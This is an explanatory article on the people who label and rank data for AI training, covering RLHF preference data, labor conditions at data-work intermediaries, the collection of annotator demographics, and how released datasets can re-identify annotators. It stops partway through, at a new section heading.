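# Consent, privacy and labor protections for people whose judgments train AI

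## Who are the people whose judgments train AI, and what is recorded about them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn much of their behavior from people who rank, correct and write answers. Annotators, also called data labelers or data workers, are people whom a company or research group pays or asks to label, rank, correct or write material that trains or tests an AI system. Some earn a few cents per task, while others earn a specialist's hourly rate.

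Companies that use annotators' judgments also keep records about the annotators. These may include bank details, age, ethnicity and political leanings, and sometimes a log of every keystroke in a shift. Much of this information has an ordinary use. Companies need to identify people to pay them, and researchers who study disagreement need to know which annotators disagreed with each other. But the annotators have little bargaining power, and many do not know which company receives their work. Data-protection law, research ethics and labor law each cover part of how these workers and their records are treated.

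### From one judgment to a trained model

Much of this work consists of comparing answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA released openly. An annotator sees a conversation between a user and a chatbot, with two answers to the user's last message, each from a different model. She picks a point on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marks that neither answer is valid, and gives her reason in 10 to 50 words. She may search the internet to check facts but may not ask a chatbot for help.

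Preference data records which of two or more answers a person judged better. NVIDIA's dataset holds about 40,000 pairs of answers, judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA's team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If four annotators answer 2, 2, 1 and −2, the label is 2, and the dissenting score of −2 has no effect on it.

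The conversations came from real chatbot users, and the team filtered out tasks that contained personal information. But Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal details. A single task can put both the user's and the annotator's privacy at risk.

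A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It takes in a conversation and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Under the standard formula, which carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The chatbot then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and an algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce the higher-scoring answers. This process is called reinforcement learning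 from human feedback, or RLHF. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, using a reward model trained on the general, science and coding parts of the data. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

The formula uses the same r for everybody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Some newer models relax that assumption by adding facts about the annotator, including demographic ones. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example of a difference that a single r leaves out. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group wants an answer that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. NVIDIA's procedure would discard a sharp split like this as a sign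 that the task was too subjective or that someone had been careless.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to capture disagreement among annotators. For their dataset, Community Alignment, they told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions, collected at least ten people's judgments on each of 2,582 prompts, and recorded who those people were. A developer needs to know much more about its annotators when it treats their disagreement as information rather than error.

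### Developers, intermediaries and workers

At least one other company usually stands between the developer and the annotator. In March 2026 the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, which researches multinational corporations, published a map of this trade based on press reports, union statements and companies' own publications. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 intermediaries behind Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are based in the United States, though much of the labor takes place in poorer countries. The true number is probably higher, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

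Silva divides the intermediaries into two groups. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital, typically employ or contract workers and deliver a finished service to the client. Crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, open tasks to a large pool of remote workers, treat them as independent contractors and pay by the task or project, often only if the client approves the result. The boundary between the groups is loose (Appen also refers to its "contributors"). A company of either type is a data-work platform if it recruits annotators and sells their work to AI developers. Fairwork, an academic project that rates such companies, had assessed four of the 30 and scored each below 5 out of 10.

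Large clients have great power over these firms. In 2024 Google ended a contract that supplied roughly 30 percent of Appen's revenue, citing efficiency. US annotators on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour the year before. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, reportedly the source of about a fifth of Scale AI's income, left, and a month later Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to what its contributors earn.

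Annotators often do not know which companies are behind their work. Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, according to an investigation cited in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas's report for the news agency AFP, found that non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry, and these keep many workers from speaking about what they do know. Published datasets vary in whether they name their suppliers. Wang and colleagues name Scale AI and the translation company Translated, while Zhang and colleagues mention only "a data labeling platform." This missing information matters for privacy as well as pay, because workers cannot ask a company for their data without knowing that the company has it.

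### The range of annotators

Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan crowdworker in Medellín, told Rojas that she works from home for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Andrew Lauzon of Boston did outsourced work on Google's Gemini through the subcontractor GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic fired him and almost 250 others in September 2025, after several workers had complained about pay and conditions. It declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its workers' employment conditions.

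The best-paid annotators are credentialed experts. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, has advertised work for biologists and for people who can code in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each. Experts' tasks also go beyond simple comparisons. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria those answers must meet. Each task took hours. Managers called the company buying the work "the client" and never named it.

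Some annotators are unpaid. Open Assistant, a multilingual preference dataset from 2023, relied on volunteers. Others are the developer's employees, such as the internal auditors at Meta who graded the explanations that Community Alignment's annotators wrote. Employees can also provide training data without judging anything, just by using a computer at work.

### Four kinds of record

Platforms collect **identity and payment data** first, because they need it to hire anyone. Before Katya could start, Mercor had her résumé and had interviewed her on camera using an AI interviewer named Melvin. The job offer then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

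Developers who want a balanced sample usually also record annotators' demographics. Zhang and colleagues recorded age, gender, ethnicity and education for 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The ethnicity categories differed by country. Brazilian annotators fell into racial categories, French annotators into immigrant and non-immigrant, and Indian annotators mostly into Indo-Aryan and Dravidian. In the US sample, 18 percent preferred not to state their ethnicity. The supplier also used education level, along with country, to set hourly rates of $28 to $90.

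**Psychological traits** include personality, moral values and political attitudes. Researchers can ask about them directly, as in Community Alignment, where annotators could place themselves on a scale from very left-leaning to very right-leaning or decline to answer. Researchers can also infer traits from the judgments themselves. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues wrote answers that leaned toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. They showed each participant 20 prompts and averaged the choices into a score for that person's values, without needing to ask what the person believed. Any long enough series of comparisons on such subjects is a rough test of values, whether or not the developer intends it.

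**Behavioral traces** are records of how a person works. *AB 2653* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on labor standards behind AI, quotes a 2024 *Guardian* account of African annotation centers with biometric scanners at the entrance, cameras throughout, and software that accounts for every second of a shift. Milder traces, such as the results of attention tests, are routine. In the training phase of Community Alignment, 9.4 percent of tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the question, and anyone who failed two was removed.

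Employers use traces of this kind to supervise workers, but the traces can also serve as training data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta collected its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach models how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts. Workers could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the program. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

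An invented record shows how the four kinds fit together. Suppose that a platform and a developer between them hold the following about one annotator:

| Kind of record | Entry for annotator A-20417 |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Full name, passport scan, bank account |
| Demographics | Woman, 57; lives in Molise, Italy; member of the Albanian-speaking minority; doctorate in veterinary medicine |
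| Psychological traits | Somewhat left-leaning; conscientiousness 4.6 out of 5; low score for deference to authority |
| Behavioral traces | 94 seconds on the task; 212 keystrokes; all attention tests passed |
| The judgment | "I'm struggling with a loss": second answer better (2). Reason: "Kinder, and it doesn't assume I pray." |

The last row is preference data, and the demographics, traits and traces stored with it are annotator metadata. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so the definition covers the whole table, including the 94 seconds and the remark about prayer.

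Suppose the platform keeps the first row and sends the developer the rest under the code A-20417. The developer's copy is pseudonymous data, meaning that a code replaces the name but someone can still link the code to the person. It remains personal data for anyone with reasonable means of making that link. The copy also contains quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that don't identify anyone on their own but can in combination. Italy has many 57-year-old women and many veterinarians, but Molise, one of its smallest regions, cannot have many Albanian-speaking women of that age with a doctorate in veterinary science. A colleague who saw the record might immediately know whose it was, which would be re-identification.

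EU law gives its strictest protection to special-category data, which covers ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometrics used to identify someone. Her minority status and politics are in this category, and her remark about prayer may be too. The conscientiousness score is not, although many people would rather disclose their ethnicity than the results of a personality test.

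### Worker, research participant and data subject

The same half hour of work can make someone a paid worker, a research subject and a person described by the data, which are three different legal positions. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) held all three. The study recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies, at $14 an hour. They ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that extracted a profile (age, occupation, location), inferred their preferences on about ten topics and copied out 100 of their recent queries. They then listed events from the past month, with a target of 30, and compared pairs of answers in light of all this information. The final dataset covers 87 people.

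As workers, annotators look to labor law for minimum pay, limits on hours, safe conditions and the right to organize. Much of that depends on whether the law counts them as employees, and plaintiffs in several US lawsuits against Scale AI say they are. As research participants, annotators can expect an explanation of the study, review by an ethics board and the freedom to withdraw. But the main US federal rules apply mainly to federally funded research, so a company that collects the same data with its own money may not need that review. As data subjects (the GDPR's term for people described by personal data), they can ask what an organization holds about them, get a copy, correct it and in some cases have it erased.

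The roles can conflict. A participant may leave a study at any point without penalty, but a worker who leaves a task usually forfeits the pay for it. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks, which is ordinary supervision of workers but a more unusual way to treat volunteers in a study of personal opinion. Tax law may also require a platform to keep payment records that an annotator wants erased.

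Data rights do not depend on an employment contract, which is an advantage for people at the far end of a supply chain. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan describe a map of workers in 39 African countries employed by outsourcing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. They report that some of the intermediaries did not sufficiently comply with legal requests for worker data.

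## Why collect annotators' demographics and psychological traits, and does it improve the data?

Many companies and research groups ask annotators about traits such as their ethnicity or their views on authority, although paying them doesn't require this information. They usually do so because people disagree about what is offensive, polite or helpful, and a dataset with a single answer to each question doesn't show who disagreed. Demographic records have helped identify whose judgments a dataset leaves out, but they have been much less useful for predicting how any one person will judge.

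### What a majority vote leaves out

Dataset builders commonly show the same item to several people and keep the majority's answer. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested how well that answer represents the people who voted. They reanalyzed three datasets covering eight yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a post was hate speech or whether a comment expressed disgust. For each annotator they computed Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

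κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotator matched the majority, and p_e is the share that chance would produce. An annotator who matched the majority on 90 percent of items, when chance would produce 80 percent, has a kappa of 0.5.

On some tasks, such as spotting joy, most annotators agreed with the majority to a similar degree. When labeling disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. More than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative had similarly low agreement. If anything, these figures overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

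Some of the outliers may have been careless, so the team checked whether agreement differed between social groups. They used the sentiment analysis task, in which annotators judged whether text was positive or negative, because that dataset included demographics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. Agreement did not differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

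The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 55 percent chance that a randomly chosen White annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does. The published test statistic implies that race accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in agreement. A small gap can still matter in a dataset that trains a widely used filter, because the errors are all in the same direction.

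Prabhakaran and his coauthors asked dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, to add demographics where they could do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators. Builders can release individual labels without adding demographics. The finding about disgust required only a code for each annotator, but annotators had to state their race for the finding about race.

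Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built a dataset called POPQUORN to study such differences. It contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, sampled to match the US population on sex, age and race. They rated how offensive Reddit comments and how polite emails were, rewrote emails and answered reading-comprehension questions. The demographic questions came after the work, with an explanation and the option to decline. In the offensiveness task, more than 95 percent answered them.

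On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. The pattern changed with the task, so a demographic field that matters in one project may be useless in another. Education made no significant difference to ratings of offensiveness, but college graduates rated the same email 0.15 points less polite than people with a high school degree did.

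Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with the scores that earlier annotators had given the same comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian annotators at about 0.4. They concluded that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. That inference is shaky because each comment had only about nine ratings on average. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment's average Black rating often comes from one person. A single rating is noisier than an average of five or six White ratings, which lowers its correlation with the old scores.

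Race and education also predicted accuracy on the reading questions, a pattern that Pei and Jurgens connect to unequal schooling. Those questions have right answers, so the differences in accuracy aren't evidence of a neglected point of view. A platform that used these differences to choose its workers could do real harm.

### Larger datasets with more personal detail

Later projects recruited annotators more widely and asked them more about themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links every rating of a chatbot's answer to the participant's pseudonymous code and detailed profile. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) added a psychological questionnaire to a study of offensive language in 21 countries. Meta's Community Alignment recorded political orientation along with demographics.

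| Dataset | Annotators | Judgments | What it records about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (2023) | 1,484 in the US | 45,000 annotations | Gender, race, age, occupation, education |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 in various countries, including census-matched UK and US samples | 27,172 comparisons | Background, familiarity with chatbots, stated preferences about chatbot behavior |
| D3CODE (2024) | 4,309 in 21 countries | 40 comments each | Region, gender, age, self-rated social status, moral values |
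| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

D3CODE's participants rated social-media comments and then responded to 36 statements about right and wrong. The team used these responses to calculate six scores per person, for care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. They then grouped annotators by region and by moral profile, and divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

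Six of the eight regions had a ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders that was significantly above 1, with Sub-Saharan Africa highest at 1.36. Only one of the six moral groups did, although its ratio of 1.46 was the highest of all. Another moral group scored 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Overall, grouping people by region captured the disagreement better than grouping them by their answers to 36 questions about morals. Neither captured it well, since agreement within a group never exceeded 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

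Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, which they considered highly sensitive. Annotators could state a non-binary gender, but the team set no recruitment quota for it because collecting that information is unsafe in many countries.

Community Alignment offers the best practical argument for recording demographics, because without those records the team could not have measured or corrected the skew in its sample. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators in each country to resemble the people who use generative AI there, but their first round of recruitment missed the target. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The team ran a second round aimed at underrepresented groups, but men still made up 69 percent of the Indian annotators. It then selected a group of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, and gave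 up on balancing education.

The political question produced less complete data. Almost half the Italian annotators have no recorded position, because 18 percent preferred not to answer and another 31 percent said they did not think of themselves in those terms.

Detailed profiles of annotators are also of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models gave answers with similar values, so people with traditional views often had no suitable answer to choose. The team had a model, rather than human judges, pick the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to a given set of values, then trained chatbots on these choices. With PRISM's original answers, the chatbots barely moved toward those values. The team then prompted a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. Chatbots fine-tuned on choices among these answers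 beat their untrained versions in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, without any information about annotators.

### Do demographics predict individual judgments?

We may learn little about any one member of a group from a difference between group averages. Assuming that the average describes each member is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership adds to a model already trained on each person's own judgments. They used labels from 5,002 American annotators who had judged whether comments were toxic.

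The basic model learned from each annotator's earlier labels. A second model added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. A third kept those components but shuffled annotators into random groups. The model with real groups did not significantly improve on either of the others. For women, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally, compared with 62.3 for the model with real gender groups and 62.4 for the one with random groups.

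Demographics might still help predict the ratings of a new annotator, who has no earlier labels to learn from. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues examined this using five datasets with 2,614 annotators. The data included POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and the sentiment labels in which Prabhakaran's team had found the racial gap. The researchers had a language model predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, the text plus a code number identifying the person, or all of these together.

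When the model had seen an annotator's other ratings in training, demographics helped somewhat, but the code number helped far more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely improved on the text alone.

To find out why the attributes helped only with annotators the model had already seen, the researchers separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those who shared theirs with others. The gains came mainly from the unique ones. The model had learned to use a combination such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, woman, college degree" to recognize an individual, and had learned little about how Hispanic women in their forties judge texts. The same combinations can help a person reading the data identify an annotator.

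These results are compatible with the group differences in the same data. A shift of 0.29 points in an average only weakly predicts individual ratings on a five-point scale, where any two people who disagree are at least a full point apart. Similarly, when Community Alignment's researchers surveyed 15,000 people, the values behind people's choices varied widely within each country but, on everyday prompts, did not differ significantly between countries.

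The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which annotators' demographics improved predictions and their code numbers made predictions worse. Both of Orlikowski's own studies used American annotators and mostly general content. Group differences tend to be larger when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators judge homophobic comments, so demographics may predict more in tasks focused on such content.

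An annotator's past answers predict her judgments better than her demographics do, but they also carry privacy risks. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model that can imitate one annotator's judgments has learned something about her preferences. But anyone who already has those answers has little reason to add her age, race and sexuality to improve predictions.

### Asking about experience instead

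Dataset creators can also ask annotators about knowledge and experience relevant to the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues listed lived experience and expertise as things a dataset might record, and cited earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. *Beyond Demographics* cites a 2024 study of sexism in which attitudes toward sexism mattered more than demographics, although that study used one dataset and only 600 training examples.

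Questions about experience work best when they concern a skill or a place. Whether someone reads Tamil, has worked as a nurse or grew up in Lagos may determine whether they can do the task, and most people will answer without much worry. Other questions about experience are at least as intrusive as the ones they replace. "Have you received abuse because of your religion?" can reveal the person's religion along with a painful event, and questions about sexism can reveal their politics. A team also can't learn from such answers whether it has recruited too few Black or older annotators.

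Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) selected annotators largely by language and local experience for *Pluralis v0.1*, which tests whether chatbots respond safely and appropriately to pictures and questions from six places in Asia. One question is whether to give someone a clock. This is harmless in most countries but taboo in Chinese cultural settings, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. An annotator needs to know this custom to judge the chatbot's reply, and her age or income matters much less.

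The teams in the six places made different choices about collecting demographics. Taiwan's team recruited volunteers of different genders and professions but collected no detailed demographics. It said the information was irrelevant to the research and that collecting it would have meant retaining more personal data. Bangladesh's team collected none from its three volunteers, partly because the group was so small and identifiable. For India, the paper reports the gender balance, median age, religion and locations of 12 annotators in groups of four.

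Four people are far too few to show how religion affects judgments, but readers can see from the Indian records that everyone in the Hindi and Tamil groups was Hindu. That matters because the benchmark tests for religious insensitivity. Readers can't check the religions of the Taiwan volunteers and have to trust the team's description of them as diverse. A summary for each group is enough for this check and doesn't require linking anyone's religion to her ratings.

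### A necessity test

Before asking annotators anything, a project team can write down, for each field, the question it answers, the sample it needs, and whether a less sensitive field would do. EU law contains a related principle, data minimisation. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a general guide for developers, similarly advises teams to record the options they rejected and the trade-offs.

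The test should include sample size because small groups tend to be dropped from the analysis. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded every group with fewer than 50 annotators, which removed two Middle Eastern people and the only non-binary person. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which reused POPQUORN, also left out annotations by people who had withheld demographic details. Members of the smallest groups thus disclose the most identifying information and may not benefit from it.

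A standard formula gives the number of annotators needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level:

N = 7.85 / (d² × p × (1 − p))

Here d is the gap in standard deviations and p is the smaller group's share of the pool. The racial gap in the sentiment data was about 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 870 people if the two groups are equal, and about 2,100 if the smaller group makes up 12 percent of the pool, which was the Black share of Community Alignment's 672 US annotators.

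Suppose a US developer wants to build a filter for racist insults. It fears that an ordinary majority vote would overrule the Black annotators, and it can afford to pay 900 annotators, half of them Black. Someone on the team has drafted a long questionnaire.

| Field | Question it answers | Sample it needs | Less sensitive alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator code | Does the same person keep disagreeing with the majority? | Dozens of ratings per person | None | Keep |
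| Race | Do Black annotators judge these comments differently? | About 870 | None that answers this question | Keep, with broad categories |
| Familiarity with African American English | Did the annotator understand the comment? | No minimum, since it serves to assign tasks | Already mild | Keep |
| Age and gender | Is the pool badly skewed? | Enough for reliable totals | Broad age bands | Count at recruitment, keep apart from ratings |
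| Education | None in this project | – | – | Drop |
| Political orientation | Do political views explain the disagreement? | About 870, plus replacements for people who decline | Past ratings, if the aim is prediction | Drop |
| Sexual orientation | None, since the comments concern race | – | – | Drop |
| Moral-values questionnaire | Do values explain disagreement within racial groups? | Probably thousands | Past ratings, if the aim is prediction | Drop |

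What to collect depends on the project and the budget. A filter for homophobic insults would call for asking about sexual orientation instead of race, and for a plan to recruit enough gay annotators. If the budget covered only 300 annotators, 12 percent of them Black, the developer could reliably detect a gap between Black annotators and the rest only if it were about half a standard deviation or larger, more than twice the gap in the sentiment data. The developer would then hold data on 300 people's race and probably still not know whether the majority vote was overruling Black annotators, so it should either recruit more of them or not ask about race.

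## Can annotators be identified from a released dataset?

Dataset creators usually replace annotators' names with codes before they publish. Some annotators remain identifiable anyway, mainly those with an unusual combination of attributes and those who wrote about their own lives or work. To put a name to a record, an attacker needs a record that stands out and some outside knowledge to match it with. ("Attacker" is the usual word in privacy research for anyone who tries this, including a curious colleague.)

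### Uniqueness and k-anonymity

A record is unique if no other record in the dataset has the same combination of quasi-identifiers, such as country, age band and ethnicity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination with at least k − 1 others. When k is 5, someone who knows all of an annotator's quasi-identifiers will find at least five records that could be hers. A single unique record reduces k to 1 for the whole dataset.

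Being indistinguishable from others in a group doesn't protect a person's sensitive information if everyone in the group shares it. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows that the woman next door took part in a medical study. If the dataset contains only two women and both are ill, that person learns that the neighbor is ill without knowing which record is hers. A second measure, l-diversity, therefore requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute.

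A short calculation shows how quickly people become unique. Suppose a dataset describes 3,603 annotators, the number in Meta's Community Alignment, by 5 countries, 6 age bands, 3 genders, 5 education levels and 8 ethnic groups. Multiplying these gives 3,600 possible combinations, or cells. If every cell is equally likely, the chance that a given annotator is alone in hers is the chance that all 3,602 others are somewhere else:

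(1 − 1/3,600)^3,602 ≈ 0.37

About 1,325 people would be alone, even though each question on its own puts them in a group of hundreds.

Real annotators are spread unevenly. Suppose half of them fall into 36 common cells, about 50 people to a cell, and the other half are scattered over the remaining 3,564. Almost nobody in the common cells would be alone in their cell, but each person in the scattered half would have a 60 percent chance of being alone. The share of unique records in the whole dataset would drop from 37 to 30 percent, but almost all of the risk would fall on people with rare profiles.

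A record that is unique in a dataset can still match many people in the country. The example has 720 cells per country, so an average Italian cell would cover about 80,000 of Italy's residents, and a stranger who finds a unique Italian record would still have about that many candidates. But a colleague who knows that a certain woman took part, and knows her age and background, can use those details to find her record.

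### Demographic combinations

The risk of identification depends largely on how precise the released attributes are. Kibsgaard and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. The figure falls to 53 percent with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18 percent with county. Date of birth accounts for much of the risk, since it alone sorts people into nearly 30,000 groups. Annotators are much harder to identify from a dataset that gives only age bands and countries.

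In 1997 Sweeney used a ZIP code, gender and date of birth to find the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Skeptics of such demonstrations object that released datasets are incomplete, so a record that matches Weld on all three details could belong to someone else if his own record is missing.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested that objection in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Their model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes occur together, then estimates p, the probability that a random person has a given profile. The chance that the profile is unique in a population of n people is (1 − p)^(n − 1), the formula used above for the cells. Weld's profile had a 58 percent chance of being unique in Massachusetts. The chance that Sweeney had the right man was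 higher, 77 percent, because a guess between two or three people with the same profile is sometimes correct. If the record had also listed his five children, the figure would have been 99.8 percent.

An incomplete dataset therefore protects people less than the skeptics suggest, at least when its records are detailed. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts unique. Preference datasets typically publish only about five or six, in broad categories, so that figure doesn't apply to them. But it does show that a developer who adds a long questionnaire risks making annotators identifiable.

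Kibsgaard and colleagues examined the participant tables of six public brain-imaging datasets and found that age, race, income and location caused most of the risk of identification, while psychological test scores caused very little. Few outsiders know a person's test scores, so few can use them to find that person's record. But anyone who finds the record by other means learns the scores. In a study of drinking, for example, one participant was the only 25-year-old woman. Anyone who knew her age and that she had taken part could discover that she had reported a serious alcohol problem.

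Serious weaknesses were rare in the six datasets. But while choosing them, the team found other datasets in the same public repository with variables that could identify participants and needed to be changed.

### Worker codes

An attacker doesn't need the demographics if an annotator's ID leads to a name. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small paid tasks, each worker has a 14-character ID that many researchers thought was anonymous. Lease (2013) warned colleagues in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* that this was wrong. Amazon attached the same ID to the worker's activity elsewhere on its site. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), a web search for the ID often turned up the person's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a name and photograph. Amazon's staff told Lease that they would probably not break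 the link and would instead teach workers about it.

Lease urged researchers to stop posting the IDs online, as some workers had explicitly requested. The practice continued for a while. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourced language research, cites a 2015 study that ranked its workers by ID in a published figure.

Dataset creators can avoid this by generating a new random code for each release. If a code stays the same across projects, anyone with several of the datasets can combine them, even if the code never leads to a shopping account. *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences. One said that requesters ask about income, sexual preferences and racial views one at a time, and that whoever adds up the answers "knows you better than your wife."

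### Judgments and behavior as fingerprints

Opinions can identify people even without demographic data. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a competition. They matched some of the customers to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method and describes how it works. The attacker represents each person as a list of ratings, gives extra weight to films that few people rate, and looks for the most similar list in the other dataset. If the best match isn't good enough, the attacker makes no guess.

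A long series of choices between chatbot answers forms a similar pattern, especially if the answers concern religion or politics. But the Netflix attack needed a second, public record of the same person's tastes. Many people review films under their own names, but hardly anyone publishes opinions on pairs of chatbot answers. A more realistic danger is that someone links two datasets in which the same annotator appears under different codes.

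Such links are much easier to make when the two sets of data overlap more. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's comments into two profiles, and had language models match the halves. They set the confidence threshold so that nine in ten guesses were right. At that threshold, they matched 3.1 percent of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more. If two annotation projects had no prompts in common, there would be nothing this direct to compare.

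Typing rhythms and mouse movements may also differ enough to tell people apart. To identify an annotator this way, an attacker would need a second recording of the same person's typing or mouse movements. Platforms, employers and makers of monitoring software are much more likely than a stranger to have one.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of behavior. In *Expanding the attack surface*, an attack that learned people's habits from location or grocery-shopping data lost accuracy only slowly as the number of people grew. Other methods do much worse in large groups. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) calculate in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that a method identifying 99 percent of people in a group of 100 and 80 percent in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21 percent in a group of 10,000. They noted that researchers had by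 then shown that techniques based on location or images work in large populations, but had not shown this for writing style or phone-app use. A high success rate among a few dozen volunteers is therefore weak evidence that a method could identify people in a typing log of thousands of workers.

### What language models have changed

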